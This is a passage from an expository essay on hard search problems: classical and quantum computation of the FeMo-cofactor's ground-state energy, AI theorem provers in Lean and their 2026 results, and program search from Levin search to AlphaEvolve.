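| Density functional theory | N^3 | 8 times |
| DMRG with D fixed | N^3 | 8 times |
| CCSD(T) | N^7 | 128 times |
| CCSD(T) restricted to nearby electrons | N | 2 times |
| Exact solution, from 20 to 40 orbitals | about 4^N | 6 × 10^11 times |

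A neural wavefunction replaces the list of weights with a network that calculates the weight of any arrangement. The program samples mostly arrangements with large weights, then adjusts the network to lower the average energy. In *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025), the transformer QiankunNet came within about 0.3 kcal/mol of DMRG on a cluster with two iron atoms. That cluster has 30 electrons in 20 orbitals and is small enough to solve exactly, so the result tests the network's accuracy but doesn't show whether it can handle systems too large for exact methods. *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026) used QiankunNet to improve samples from a quantum computer. The two-iron cluster took 563 GPU-hours, and the P-cluster, which has eight iron atoms, took 7,219. Neural wavefunctions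 have no general guarantee of accuracy, because training may stop at an energy above the true minimum.

### Worst-case hardness

QMA, the quantum analogue of NP, contains the problems whose proposed solutions a quantum computer can check efficiently. These solutions may themselves be quantum states. Alexei Kitaev proved around 1999 that estimating ground-state energies is QMA-complete for systems whose particles interact in small groups, so even quantum computers probably cannot solve the hardest cases efficiently. His proof constructs a system whose ground state encodes every step of a computation, with interactions chosen so that the ground-state energy indicates the result.

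Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that ground-state problems for repelling electrons are also QMA-complete if a designer can set a different magnetic field at every site. They also showed that an efficient way to compute the exact density functional would solve every problem in QMA. In 2022, Bryan O'Gorman and colleagues removed the need for magnetic fields but relied on specially constructed orbitals. Nobody has found an ordinary molecule that encodes such a computation. Like the hardest protein sequences, such a molecule might never reach its lowest energy.

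### The case for an exponential quantum advantage

Quantum computers have an exponential advantage in ordinary chemistry only if typical molecules are easy for them and exponentially hard for classical computers. Lee, Lee and colleagues examined both conditions in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022).

The standard quantum method, phase estimation, measures the energy of a starting state. It returns the ground-state energy with probability S², where S is the overlap between the starting state and the ground state, so it needs about 1/S² repetitions. If a system has 100 independent parts and the squared overlap for each part is 0.9, S² is 0.9^100, or about 3 × 10^-5. In iron-sulphur clusters, Lee and colleagues found that the weight of the best single arrangement fell exponentially as the number of metal atoms rose from two to eight. For the largest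 clusters it was about 10^-7, so phase estimation starting from that arrangement would need about ten million repetitions.

A quantum computer can also start with an easier system and slowly change it into the target. For a simplified two-iron cluster, the estimated time varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting system. It rose as the overlap between the starting and target states fell, much as in unstructured search. A better guess would help in both cases, but a classical computer that can find one may be able to improve it into a full solution.

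Lee and colleagues also found little sign that classical methods need exponentially more computation as systems grow. Local coupled cluster calculations on hydrocarbon chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms took nearly linear time. Tensor network calculations on a model magnet of up to 1,000 sites also took nearly linear time, with an almost constant relative error. They concluded that evidence for a general exponential quantum advantage "has yet to be found". The evidence is weaker for real materials because the calculations used simplified models, and larger values of D, the tensor network's bond dimension, required too much computation to test properly in three dimensions.

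One objection comes from complexity theory. For some artificial systems, a quantum computer can find the energy efficiently from a good starting state, while a classical computer almost certainly cannot. Lee and colleagues accept this but point out that nobody has shown such systems resemble the molecules chemists study. They also do not rule out smaller quantum speed-ups, which could still be very useful. Their team included John Preskill and Ryan Babbush, two prominent researchers in quantum computing, so the conclusion did not come only from specialists in classical methods.

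### The iron-molybdenum cofactor

The test case in this dispute is a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and one carbon atom in nitrogenase, the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. In 2017, Markus Reiher and colleagues estimated what a quantum computer would need to find the ground-state energy of a model of the cluster with 54 electrons in 54 orbitals. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) lists their estimate as about 10^15 T-gates, a resource-intensive elementary operation, on 111 error-corrected qubits. Better algorithms have since reduced the number of T-gates to 3.4 × 10^8, but they use 1,137 qubits.

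The 54-orbital model turned out to be easy despite its 4 × 10^30 arrangements. Garnet Chan recalls in *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (Quantum Frontiers, 2026) that standard methods solved it in a few hours on a laptop. Li, Li and colleagues, in work led by Chan, reported in *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase* (2018) that the model does not represent the real cofactor. The model's ground state has no unpaired electrons, while the real one has many. The model is still used as a quantum benchmark. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 6,808 cat qubits, which are designed to suppress certain errors, could solve it in 23.6 hours.

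Li and colleagues proposed a replacement with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. With 58 electrons of one spin and 55 of the other, it has 3.6 × 10^35 arrangements, about a thousandth of the number of 128-bit keys. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, reduced the problem to a much smaller search for the right starting arrangement. Three of the seven iron atoms have spins opposed to the rest, which gives 35 patterns. Each pattern allows 18 ways to distribute three extra electrons among the iron atoms, and each extra electron can occupy one of five orbitals. That makes

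35 × 18 × 5³ = 78,750 starting points.

They ranked all of these with a method that takes little computation, kept 840 for coupled cluster calculations, and used the most computationally demanding methods on only three. They also let spin-up and spin-down electrons have different orbitals, which reduced the entanglement that DMRG had to represent. One earlier DMRG study of the same model had an estimated error of about 63 kcal/mol.

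The claim of chemical accuracy is plausible, but it depends on extrapolation. DMRG and coupled cluster gave final energies within 0.6 kcal/mol of each other, even though their errors have different causes. Zhai and colleagues' more cautious range is ±1.25 kcal/mol, slightly wider than chemical accuracy requires. The lowest energy that DMRG reached without extrapolation, a strict upper limit on the ground-state energy, was 8.76 kcal/mol above their estimate. The coupled cluster figure includes a correction of about 2.5 kcal/mol that they scaled up from a two-iron cluster. They acknowledge that no formal theory supports the extrapolations.

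The comparison of running times also depends on extrapolation. Zhai and colleagues calculate that their DMRG work, which took 2.8 million processor-core hours, would take 46 seconds on the Frontier supercomputer running at full speed. Reaching an accuracy of 1 kcal/mol with DMRG, without extrapolation, would take about 23 hours, compared with a 2025 estimate of 8.6 hours for a quantum computer. Neither figure includes all the practical overhead, and the quantum computer would need about 4.5 million physical qubits, according to Eurasia Review's *Seven Iron Atoms And The Real Test Of Quantum Advantage*.

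The same insight would help the quantum method. The best starting arrangement in the 2026 work has an overlap of 0.45 with the DMRG state, so phase estimation would need about five repetitions instead of ten million. This estimate counts any state within 1 kcal/mol of the minimum energy as a success.

A second group, Honghui Shang's team, has since used a different method on the model, combining QiankunNet with a statistical method called quantum Monte Carlo. The calculation won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific supercomputing. *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the code ran at 1.456 × 10^18 double-precision operations a second on 20,480 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. Eurasia Review reports that the full calculation took 105 minutes on 1,280 nodes. Neither article gives the energy or its error,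 so they don't show whether the calculation confirms the earlier value.

Quantum hardware has not yet outperformed these classical methods. In Caltech's *New Hybrid Quantum–Classical Computing Approach Used to Study Chemical Systems*, a researcher says a combined quantum and classical calculation on a four-iron cluster did not definitively beat every classical algorithm.

Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026) reports two reservations about the January result. James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, doubts that success with one molecule after twenty years of work will transfer to others. Chan replies that similar methods have worked on clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms. Much of this evidence comes from his own group, although outsiders can check the code and data. Daniel Suess, a chemist at MIT, notes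 that the result describes only the enzyme's resting state, while the reaction passes through a sequence of states. The article also says the energy matched experiment, but Zhai and colleagues state that nobody can measure the model's total energy.

Chemists care more about energy differences between states, and these remain uncertain. At least two spin patterns have the same energy within the error of the calculation. Earlier studies with density functional theory favoured one of them and mostly overlooked the other, and their rankings changed with the choice of functional. Zhai and colleagues also ran a coupled cluster method on a larger model with 277 electrons in 404 orbitals. These electrons can be arranged in about 10^223 ways, more than the number of legal Go positions. The method's rankings were uncertain by about 5 kcal/mol.

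### Dynamics and strongly correlated materials

Whitfield expects quantum computers to be most useful for simulating how electrons change over time. When something disturbs a system, entanglement spreads, often in proportion to the time elapsed. The number of terms D then grows exponentially, so a simulation that needs D = 1,000 after one interval would need about a million after two. Approximations may still help. Lee and colleagues note that heavy atoms often move almost classically, and that a system losing energy to its surroundings may also be easier to simulate.

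Strongly correlated materials, in which electrons strongly constrain one another's motion, are hard to simulate even in their ground states. Physicists study high-temperature superconductors with the Hubbard model, a grid on which electrons hop between neighbouring sites and repel each other when they share one. Different patterns of charge and spin can have almost equal energies, so a small error may lead to the wrong pattern. For strips of up to 16 by 4 sites, Lee and colleagues found that the error fell roughly as a power of D. Chan says that more recent simulations of the two-dimensional model show no exponential increase in difficulty with size. The computation required may therefore grow only polynomially with size but still be too large for detailed models of real materials.

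Sampling the output of a random quantum circuit, which applies randomly chosen operations to a set of qubits, is closer to guessing a random key. Chan contrasts these circuits with the cofactor because there is strong evidence that any classical method needs exponential time to sample from a circuit without noise. Classical programs did reproduce Google's 2019 experiment, mostly by brute force, but improved quantum processors soon outpaced them.

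## Searching for mathematical proofs

Lean checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language. This gives mathematicians a much better verifier than chemists have, because a chemist who has calculated a molecule's energy has no quick way to show that no lower energy exists. Most recent work uses Lean with Mathlib, a shared library of proved results.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user enters commands called tactics, each of which simplifies the goal that Lean displays. The first tactic rewrites the two numbers as 2x and 2y, so the goal becomes finding a whole number z for which 2x + 2y = 2z. The second supplies z = x + y, and the third confirms the equation by algebra. If the user supplies z = x instead, the third tactic fails.

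The possible sequences of tactics form a tree. With b tactics to choose from at each step, a proof of D steps is one of b^D sequences. For 30 tactics and 60 steps, that is about 4 × 10^88. The number of choices at each step is actually unlimited, because a tactic can contain any formula, such as x + y. A prover therefore needs a policy that proposes a few tactics at a time, and the bound of depth divided by probability applies to its search.

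### What Lean checks

The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

The kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. In one case, their wording allowed a quantity to be zero, so the equation imposed no real condition. The model found a counterexample to that version, which they did not count as a success. Mathlib also lacks some of the geometry these conjectures need, so a few of the Lean proofs assume geometric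 facts and show only that the conclusion follows from them.

### Lemmas

A lemma is an intermediate result that a prover can establish separately. Suppose a good policy leaves three plausible tactics at each of 60 steps. A full search would cover 3^60, or about 4 × 10^28, sequences. If five known lemmas divide the proof into six parts of ten steps, the prover has to search at most 6 × 3^10, or about 354,000, sequences. Even if it has to search a thousand wrong divisions before finding the right one, the total is about 350 million.

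Finding the right lemmas is the difficult part, because a prover can waste a search on a lemma that is false, or prove one that doesn't help with the theorem. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, so a prover can test whether a lemma would be useful before trying to prove it.

Lemmas also make proofs shorter. If each of thirty lemmas uses the one before it twice, a proof written out in full without them repeats the starting result 2^30 (about a billion) times. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved around 1979 that, in ordinary first-order logic, removing lemmas can lengthen a proof by more than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

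People divide proofs in the same way. The formalisation of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less common among larger numbers, began with a map of the required statements and how they depend on one another. Volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend could each prove one statement, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

### AlphaProof

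Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, applies AlphaZero's combination of self-training and tree search to proving theorems in Lean. Its neural network proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. Some tactics split a goal into parts, as induction separates the first case from the general step. The program has to prove every part, so it scores the split by the hardest one.

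The developers first trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 tactics from proofs that people had written in Lean. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inexact, but they were still useful for training because Lean can check a proof or disproof of a formal statement even if it doesn't match the original problem. AlphaProof attempted the statements and learned from the proofs it found. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

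For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the attempt. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, and AlphaProof learns from those it can solve. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. One of the three was solved by only five of the more than 600 contestants. AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

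Extra computation had limited benefit for AlphaProof. On a collection of past Olympiad problems, it solved about 33 per cent with two TPU-minutes per problem, 44 per cent with 12 TPU-hours, and 58 per cent with 500 TPU-days, which included training on variants. The largest budget was 360,000 times the smallest.

### Later provers

According to Lean's project history, Harmonic's Aristotle achieved a gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover achieved a silver one. Seed-Prover writes long stretches of proof instead of single tactics. It proposes lemmas, keeps the ones it can prove in Lean, and uses them in the main proof.

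Other systems write proofs in ordinary language and use a second model to check them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several. In one, Danus, a group of agents shares a graph of verified facts, so each agent can use lemmas that others have proved. Danus used GPT-5.5 to solve a problem about matroids, which are abstract versions of linear independence, in about five days, after GPT-5.5 Pro alone had found no solution. Danus's successor, Pharos, used GPT-6 Astra to find a new proof of a known theorem in 20 hours, after Astra had failed even with expert guidance. Liu helped develop both systems and selected the examples, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

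### The results of 2026

The table lists the year's most discussed results. Except for the Riemann hypothesis, their status comes mainly from Liu's November notes.

| Result | Date | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture, disproof | May | Written proof | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, disproof | July | Explicit formulas | Verified in Isabelle, another proof checker, within a day |
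| Navier-Stokes blow-up with an external force | September | About 230,000 lines of Lean | Lean accepts the proof; critics dispute whether the formal statement matches the problem |
| 722 manuscripts from OpenAI | October | Papers, many with Lean proofs | About half unverified at release; three withdrawn and fourteen revised within days |
| Navier-Stokes blow-up without a force | November | About 600,000 lines of Lean and a numerical part | No independent check; numerical part unreleased |
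| Riemann hypothesis | November | About 17 million lines of Lean | Lean and Mathlib communities certify statement and proof; no full human review |

The unit-distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with more of these pairs than the conjecture allows.

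The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It says that the formulas are reversible if they change volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three variables. Anyone can check it by calculating the volume factor and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The counterexample extends to every higher dimension if the extra variables are left unchanged, but the two-variable case, which interests experts most, remains open.

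A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced one with 668 rows, the smallest size for which mathematicians were still looking for an example. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a table of that size, but checking one requires comparing only 222,778 pairs of rows.

The Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids with viscosity. OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid that is pushed by an external force and reaches infinite speed somewhere after a finite time. Liu stresses that this differs from the problem with no external force. But the official description of the million-dollar prize problem allows a breakdown with a smooth force, so a correct proof of this kind could qualify for the prize.

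Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging almost five million messages at an estimated cost of several million dollars. Another model took 17 hours to formalise it. The formal proof has 230,000 lines, and even with only two options for each line, there would be 2^230,000 possible texts. But the agents could start from a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. The combined force in their version was not smooth, and the agents had to fix that.

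*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) records that mathematicians working independently of OpenAI have formalised some of its October results. But when Liu's collaborators ran their checking program on 11 of the preprints, it found mistakes in every one. A mistake need not invalidate a theorem, but manuscripts without a Lean proof still need careful review.

### The Riemann hypothesis

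The Riemann zeta function is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only at points with real part 1/2. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with an internal version of Claude.

The Lean and Mathlib communities issued their joint statement the next day, and IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints it in full. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, so that version predates the proof. An error in the theorem is therefore very unlikely.

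Understanding the proof has taken longer. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues released a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, followed on 2 December with a six-page account, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes. Fields medallist James Maynard notes in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof.

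One central idea in the proof is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. Among whole numbers, for example, a number divisible by 2^100 but smaller than 2^100 in absolute value must be 0. Combining divisibility and size constraints in the same way gives the estimates behind the exponent 1/2.

### Failed attempts and selection

Announced successes do not show how many attempts failed. In a test by Epoch AI, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with a fixed budget solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems. In an earlier study, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia autonomously solved four open Erdős problems out of 700 that the researchers examined.

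Khaitan and colleagues let the model choose problems that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 62 per cent, but it solved only 9 problems, or 10 per cent. It often treated a plausible reduction to a simpler problem as a proof. Its estimates still helped to rank the problems, since it solved 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance and 5 of the other 70.

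OpenAI's October release contains 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. If each family represents one solved problem, the success rate is about 9 per cent, before subtracting any results that turn out to be wrong. The rates in this section come from different problems and budgets, so they do not measure a single underlying ability, but they show that a system can produce a long list of successes while failing on most of the problems it attempts.

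The objection that companies announce whatever happened to be easy applies less to the Riemann hypothesis because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, points out, people had named it in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. Outsiders did not expect the proof so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a panel of experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. One such success shows that AI can solve more than minor problems, but not how many other famous problems the same models tried and failed to solve.

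### The theory of proof search

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. For any computer program P, take the statement "P eventually stops". If P stops, a record of its run is a proof. If P never stops, a sound system cannot prove that it does. A program that decided provability could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

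A search through all proofs in order of length eventually finds a proof if there is one. But no computable formula gives a maximum length for the shortest proof in terms of the length of the statement. If there were such a formula, a program could check every proof up to that length and then stop.

Limiting the length of the proof makes the problem decidable, but it is still hard. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete when running time is measured in terms of n. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. It is as hard as satisfiability because any formula can be turned into the statement "some assignment satisfies this formula". A sound system can prove this statement only if such an assignment exists, in which case writing it down and checking each clause gives a short proof.

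In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, written before anyone had defined NP, Kurt Gödel asked how fast the work of finding an n-symbol proof must grow as n increases. He wrote that if it grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but a result from the 1990s connects proof search to cryptography. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák studied Extended Frege, a system of propositional logic in which a proof can give long formulas short names. They showed that a program that always found a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one would break RSA.

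Suppose an attacker has an RSA ciphertext c and wants the last bit of the message. Extended Frege has a short proof that two different messages cannot have the same ciphertext. If the true message ends in 0, substituting it into that proof gives a short proof that no message ending in 1 encrypts to c. If the true message ends in 1, that statement is false and has no proof. The attacker doesn't know the message, but can run the proof-search program for as long as it would need to find the short proof. If the program finds a proof, the last bit is 0. Otherwise, the bit is 1. The same method reveals the other bits.

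A large quantum computer would break RSA. But in 2024 Noel Arteche, Gaia Carenini and Matthew Gray proved a similar result for quantum proof search, assuming that a lattice problem is hard.

### A theorem that hides a key

As far as anyone knows, proving a theorem can be exactly as hard as finding an AES key. For example, someone could pick a random 128-bit key, encrypt two known blocks with it and publish the ciphertexts. The theorem would be that some 128-bit key turns the two blocks into those ciphertexts. The person who picked the key can prove this by writing it down and carrying out both encryptions, which takes at most about 57,000 gate operations.

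Anyone else faces a proof tree with 2^128 choices at the first step and no real choices afterwards. Training the policy on other theorems of this kind does not help, because each has its own random key. Lemmas do not help either. A lemma giving the first byte of the key would cut the search by a factor of 256, but nobody knows how to prove it without finding the whole key. There is no general argument that some key must fit, because at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible pairs of ciphertexts come from a key.

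If someone instead picks the two ciphertexts at random, almost certainly no key fits. When no key fits, that fact is also a theorem, but the only known way to prove it is to rule out all 2^128 keys, so it has no known short proof.

### Chosen questions and reusable structure

One explanation for why provers succeed on so many real problems is that mathematicians mostly ask questions whose proofs people can find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes all provable statements as a network that grows from the axioms. If each round joins every pair of statements from the round before with "and", k statements become roughly k², then k⁴, then k⁸. Almost all of these interest no one, and human mathematics is a tiny part of the network. People choose questions that connect to known theory and drop those on which they make no progress.

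The other explanation is that mathematics has reusable structure, so methods that work on one problem often help with another. The Riemann proof fits this explanation well. Alpöge says it derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related theorem about function fields, and his timeline begins with an October announcement by OpenAI that also drew on Stepanov's ideas. Partial results also came before the full proof, whereas nobody guessing a random key can prove that two-thirds of it is correct. In August, Alpöge and a colleague claimed a proof that more than 67.25 per cent of the relevant zeros have real part 1/2 (*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026)). One of OpenAI's October results excluded zeros with a real part above 11/12.

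There may also be more than one way to prove the theorem. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of over 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

Mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis for its consequences and had failed to prove it for 167 years, so the choice of easy questions cannot explain this case. Choice still matters, because they studied the hypothesis partly because its function-field version had been proved. The two explanations are compatible, since structure makes proofs possible to find and mathematicians tend to ask questions where they can already see some structure.

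Questions that nobody chose provide a better test. There are about 17 trillion Turing machines, or simple abstract computers, with two symbols and five states. By 2024, a volunteer project had determined which of them stop when started on a blank tape, and the proof assistant Coq had checked the proof. A few general methods settled nearly all of the machines, and about a dozen needed individual proofs. So structure extends well beyond the questions mathematicians find interesting.

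The same project soon came across a six-state machine called Antihydra. It starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, and it stops only if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The numbers behave as if their parity were random, so the machine almost certainly runs forever, but when the project described it in 2024, nobody knew how to prove it.

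## Searching for programs

The volunteers who studied five-state Turing machines had to determine what every one of those small programs does. Someone who needs a program usually has an easier task, because one that works is enough. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search that finds a working program for any problem with a verifier, even if the searcher knows nothing else about the problem.

### Levin search

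Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of L bits a 2^-L share of the computing time. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of a longer one, which an end marker ensures.

One way to share the time is in rounds. In round k, each program of length L up to k runs for 2^(k−L) steps, so the whole round takes at most 2^k steps. When a program stops, the verifier checks its output. A program that needs t steps, including the check, finishes in the first round where 2^(k−L) is at least t. The total work up to then is about

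2^L × t

steps, and at most four times that. A program that never stops wastes only its own share.

A 30-bit program is about as long as four typed characters. Running every 30-bit program for a million steps takes about 10^15 steps, or 12 days on a processor that executes a billion steps a second. A 300-bit program would fill one short line. Running every 300-bit program for a million steps takes 2 × 10^96 steps, or 6 × 10^79 years on the same processor. There are 18 trillion times as many 300-bit strings as 256-bit keys.

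Despite this, Levin search is optimal up to a constant factor. If a program L bits long solves a type of problem, such as factoring, Levin search runs that program too, so it is at most about 2^L times slower, however large the numbers to be factored. Its running time therefore grows at the same rate as that of the best factoring method, even if nobody has discovered that method. If P equals NP, Levin search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time.

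The constant is the whole difficulty. For a program of 10,000 bytes, 2^L is about 10^24,082. The method ignores everything people know about which programs are likely to work, so each extra bit doubles the search. (Levin tree search keeps the idea of sharing time but uses a trained policy's probabilities instead of 2^-L.)

### Every five-state machine

The Busy Beaver project shows how far people can get by enumerating programs. The fifth Busy Beaver number, S(5), is the largest number of steps a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it stops. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove this is the maximum, someone had to show that every other machine either stops sooner or never stops.

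*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the project determined this value. A machine's table has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry is either blank, which stops the machine, or one of 20 instructions. That makes 21^10, or 16,679,880,978,201, possible machines, about as many as there are 44-bit programs.

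Renaming the states or swapping left and right doesn't change how long a machine runs, but these symmetries shorten the list by a factor of only about 48. Leaving out instructions that a machine never uses shortens it much more. The enumeration starts with an empty instruction table, runs the machine until it needs a missing instruction, and only then creates a branch for each possible instruction. For example, if the first instruction moves the machine right and keeps it in the starting state, the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine entries. One case therefore covers 21^9, or 794 billion, machines. The final list had 181,385,789 machines, about 92,000 times fewer than the full count.

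Automatic methods called deciders settled nearly all of these. The simplest checks whether the machine repeats an earlier arrangement of the tape, possibly shifted. Most of the others look for a set of arrangements that includes the blank tape, that no step can leave, and in which the machine never stops. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever.

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Detecting a loop or an early stop | 175,373,810 |
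| Tracking short patterns on the tape | 6,005,142 |
| Three more general ways to find a closed set | 6,617 |
| Longer runs, up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reusing the proof for an equivalent machine | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

One of the last 13, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine step by step. Every attempt to classify another, Skelet #17, failed until Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that it never stops. The Coq version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long. The online project took about two years to find the whole proof, which Coq can check in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

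For six states, the same enumeration gives about 33 billion machines. By the time of their 2025 paper, Blanchard and colleagues had about 1,214 left to decide, including Antihydra. They predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though Allen Brady made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990. Larger machines can encode famous problems directly. One with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes.

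### Sampling from a language model

A language model trained on human code assigns much more probability to useful programs than Levin search does. Suppose a function takes 200 tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^1000 possible texts of that length. If the model has a 98 per cent chance of picking an acceptable token at each step, about one sample in 57 is an acceptable function. That function would be about 20 times longer than the 300-bit program that Levin search could never reach.

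If each sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples solves it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent sample has a 1 per cent chance of being correct (p = 0.01), a hundred samples have a 63 per cent chance of including a correct one. In 2021, OpenAI's early code model Codex solved 28.8 per cent of 164 short Python problems with one sample each, and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open model 250 attempts at each of 300 real software issues. The share of issues solved rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250.

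In Brown's experiments, the success rate often rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. This happens because p varies enormously between problems. The first few samples solve the easy ones, and each tenfold increase in samples reaches problems about ten times harder for the model. Newer models solve far more problems on the first attempt, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

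These figures hold only if tests can identify a working program among the failures. When Brown and colleagues chose among answers to mathematics problems by majority vote or with a scoring model, the benefit of more samples levelled off after a few hundred.

### AlphaEvolve

When programs are sampled independently, earlier results don't guide later samples. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs with their scores. It shows some of the better ones to a language model, asks for changes, runs the new versions and adds the promising ones to the collection. This is directed evolution for code, and it needs a score that rises when a program gets slightly better. DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used millions of samples per problem, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands, partly because it used stronger models.

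AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen multiplied 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, and applying his method twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. Abraham Waksman needed only 46 in 1970, but his method relies on a × b being equal to b × a, so it fails when the entries are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's method still works in that case, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. The number of operations for n × n matrices then grows as n^2.79 instead of Strassen's n^2.81.

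DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Within Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It also made one component of the software that trains Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The company reported these figures itself, and its researchers chose the problems because a computer could score the answers.

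### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

By 2024, mathematicians had reduced the exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371 with methods that are too slow for practical use. The exponent can't fall below 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that 2.25 is achievable for complex numbers, but the proof didn't construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit construction, and other mathematicians extended the bound to every number system in which division works.

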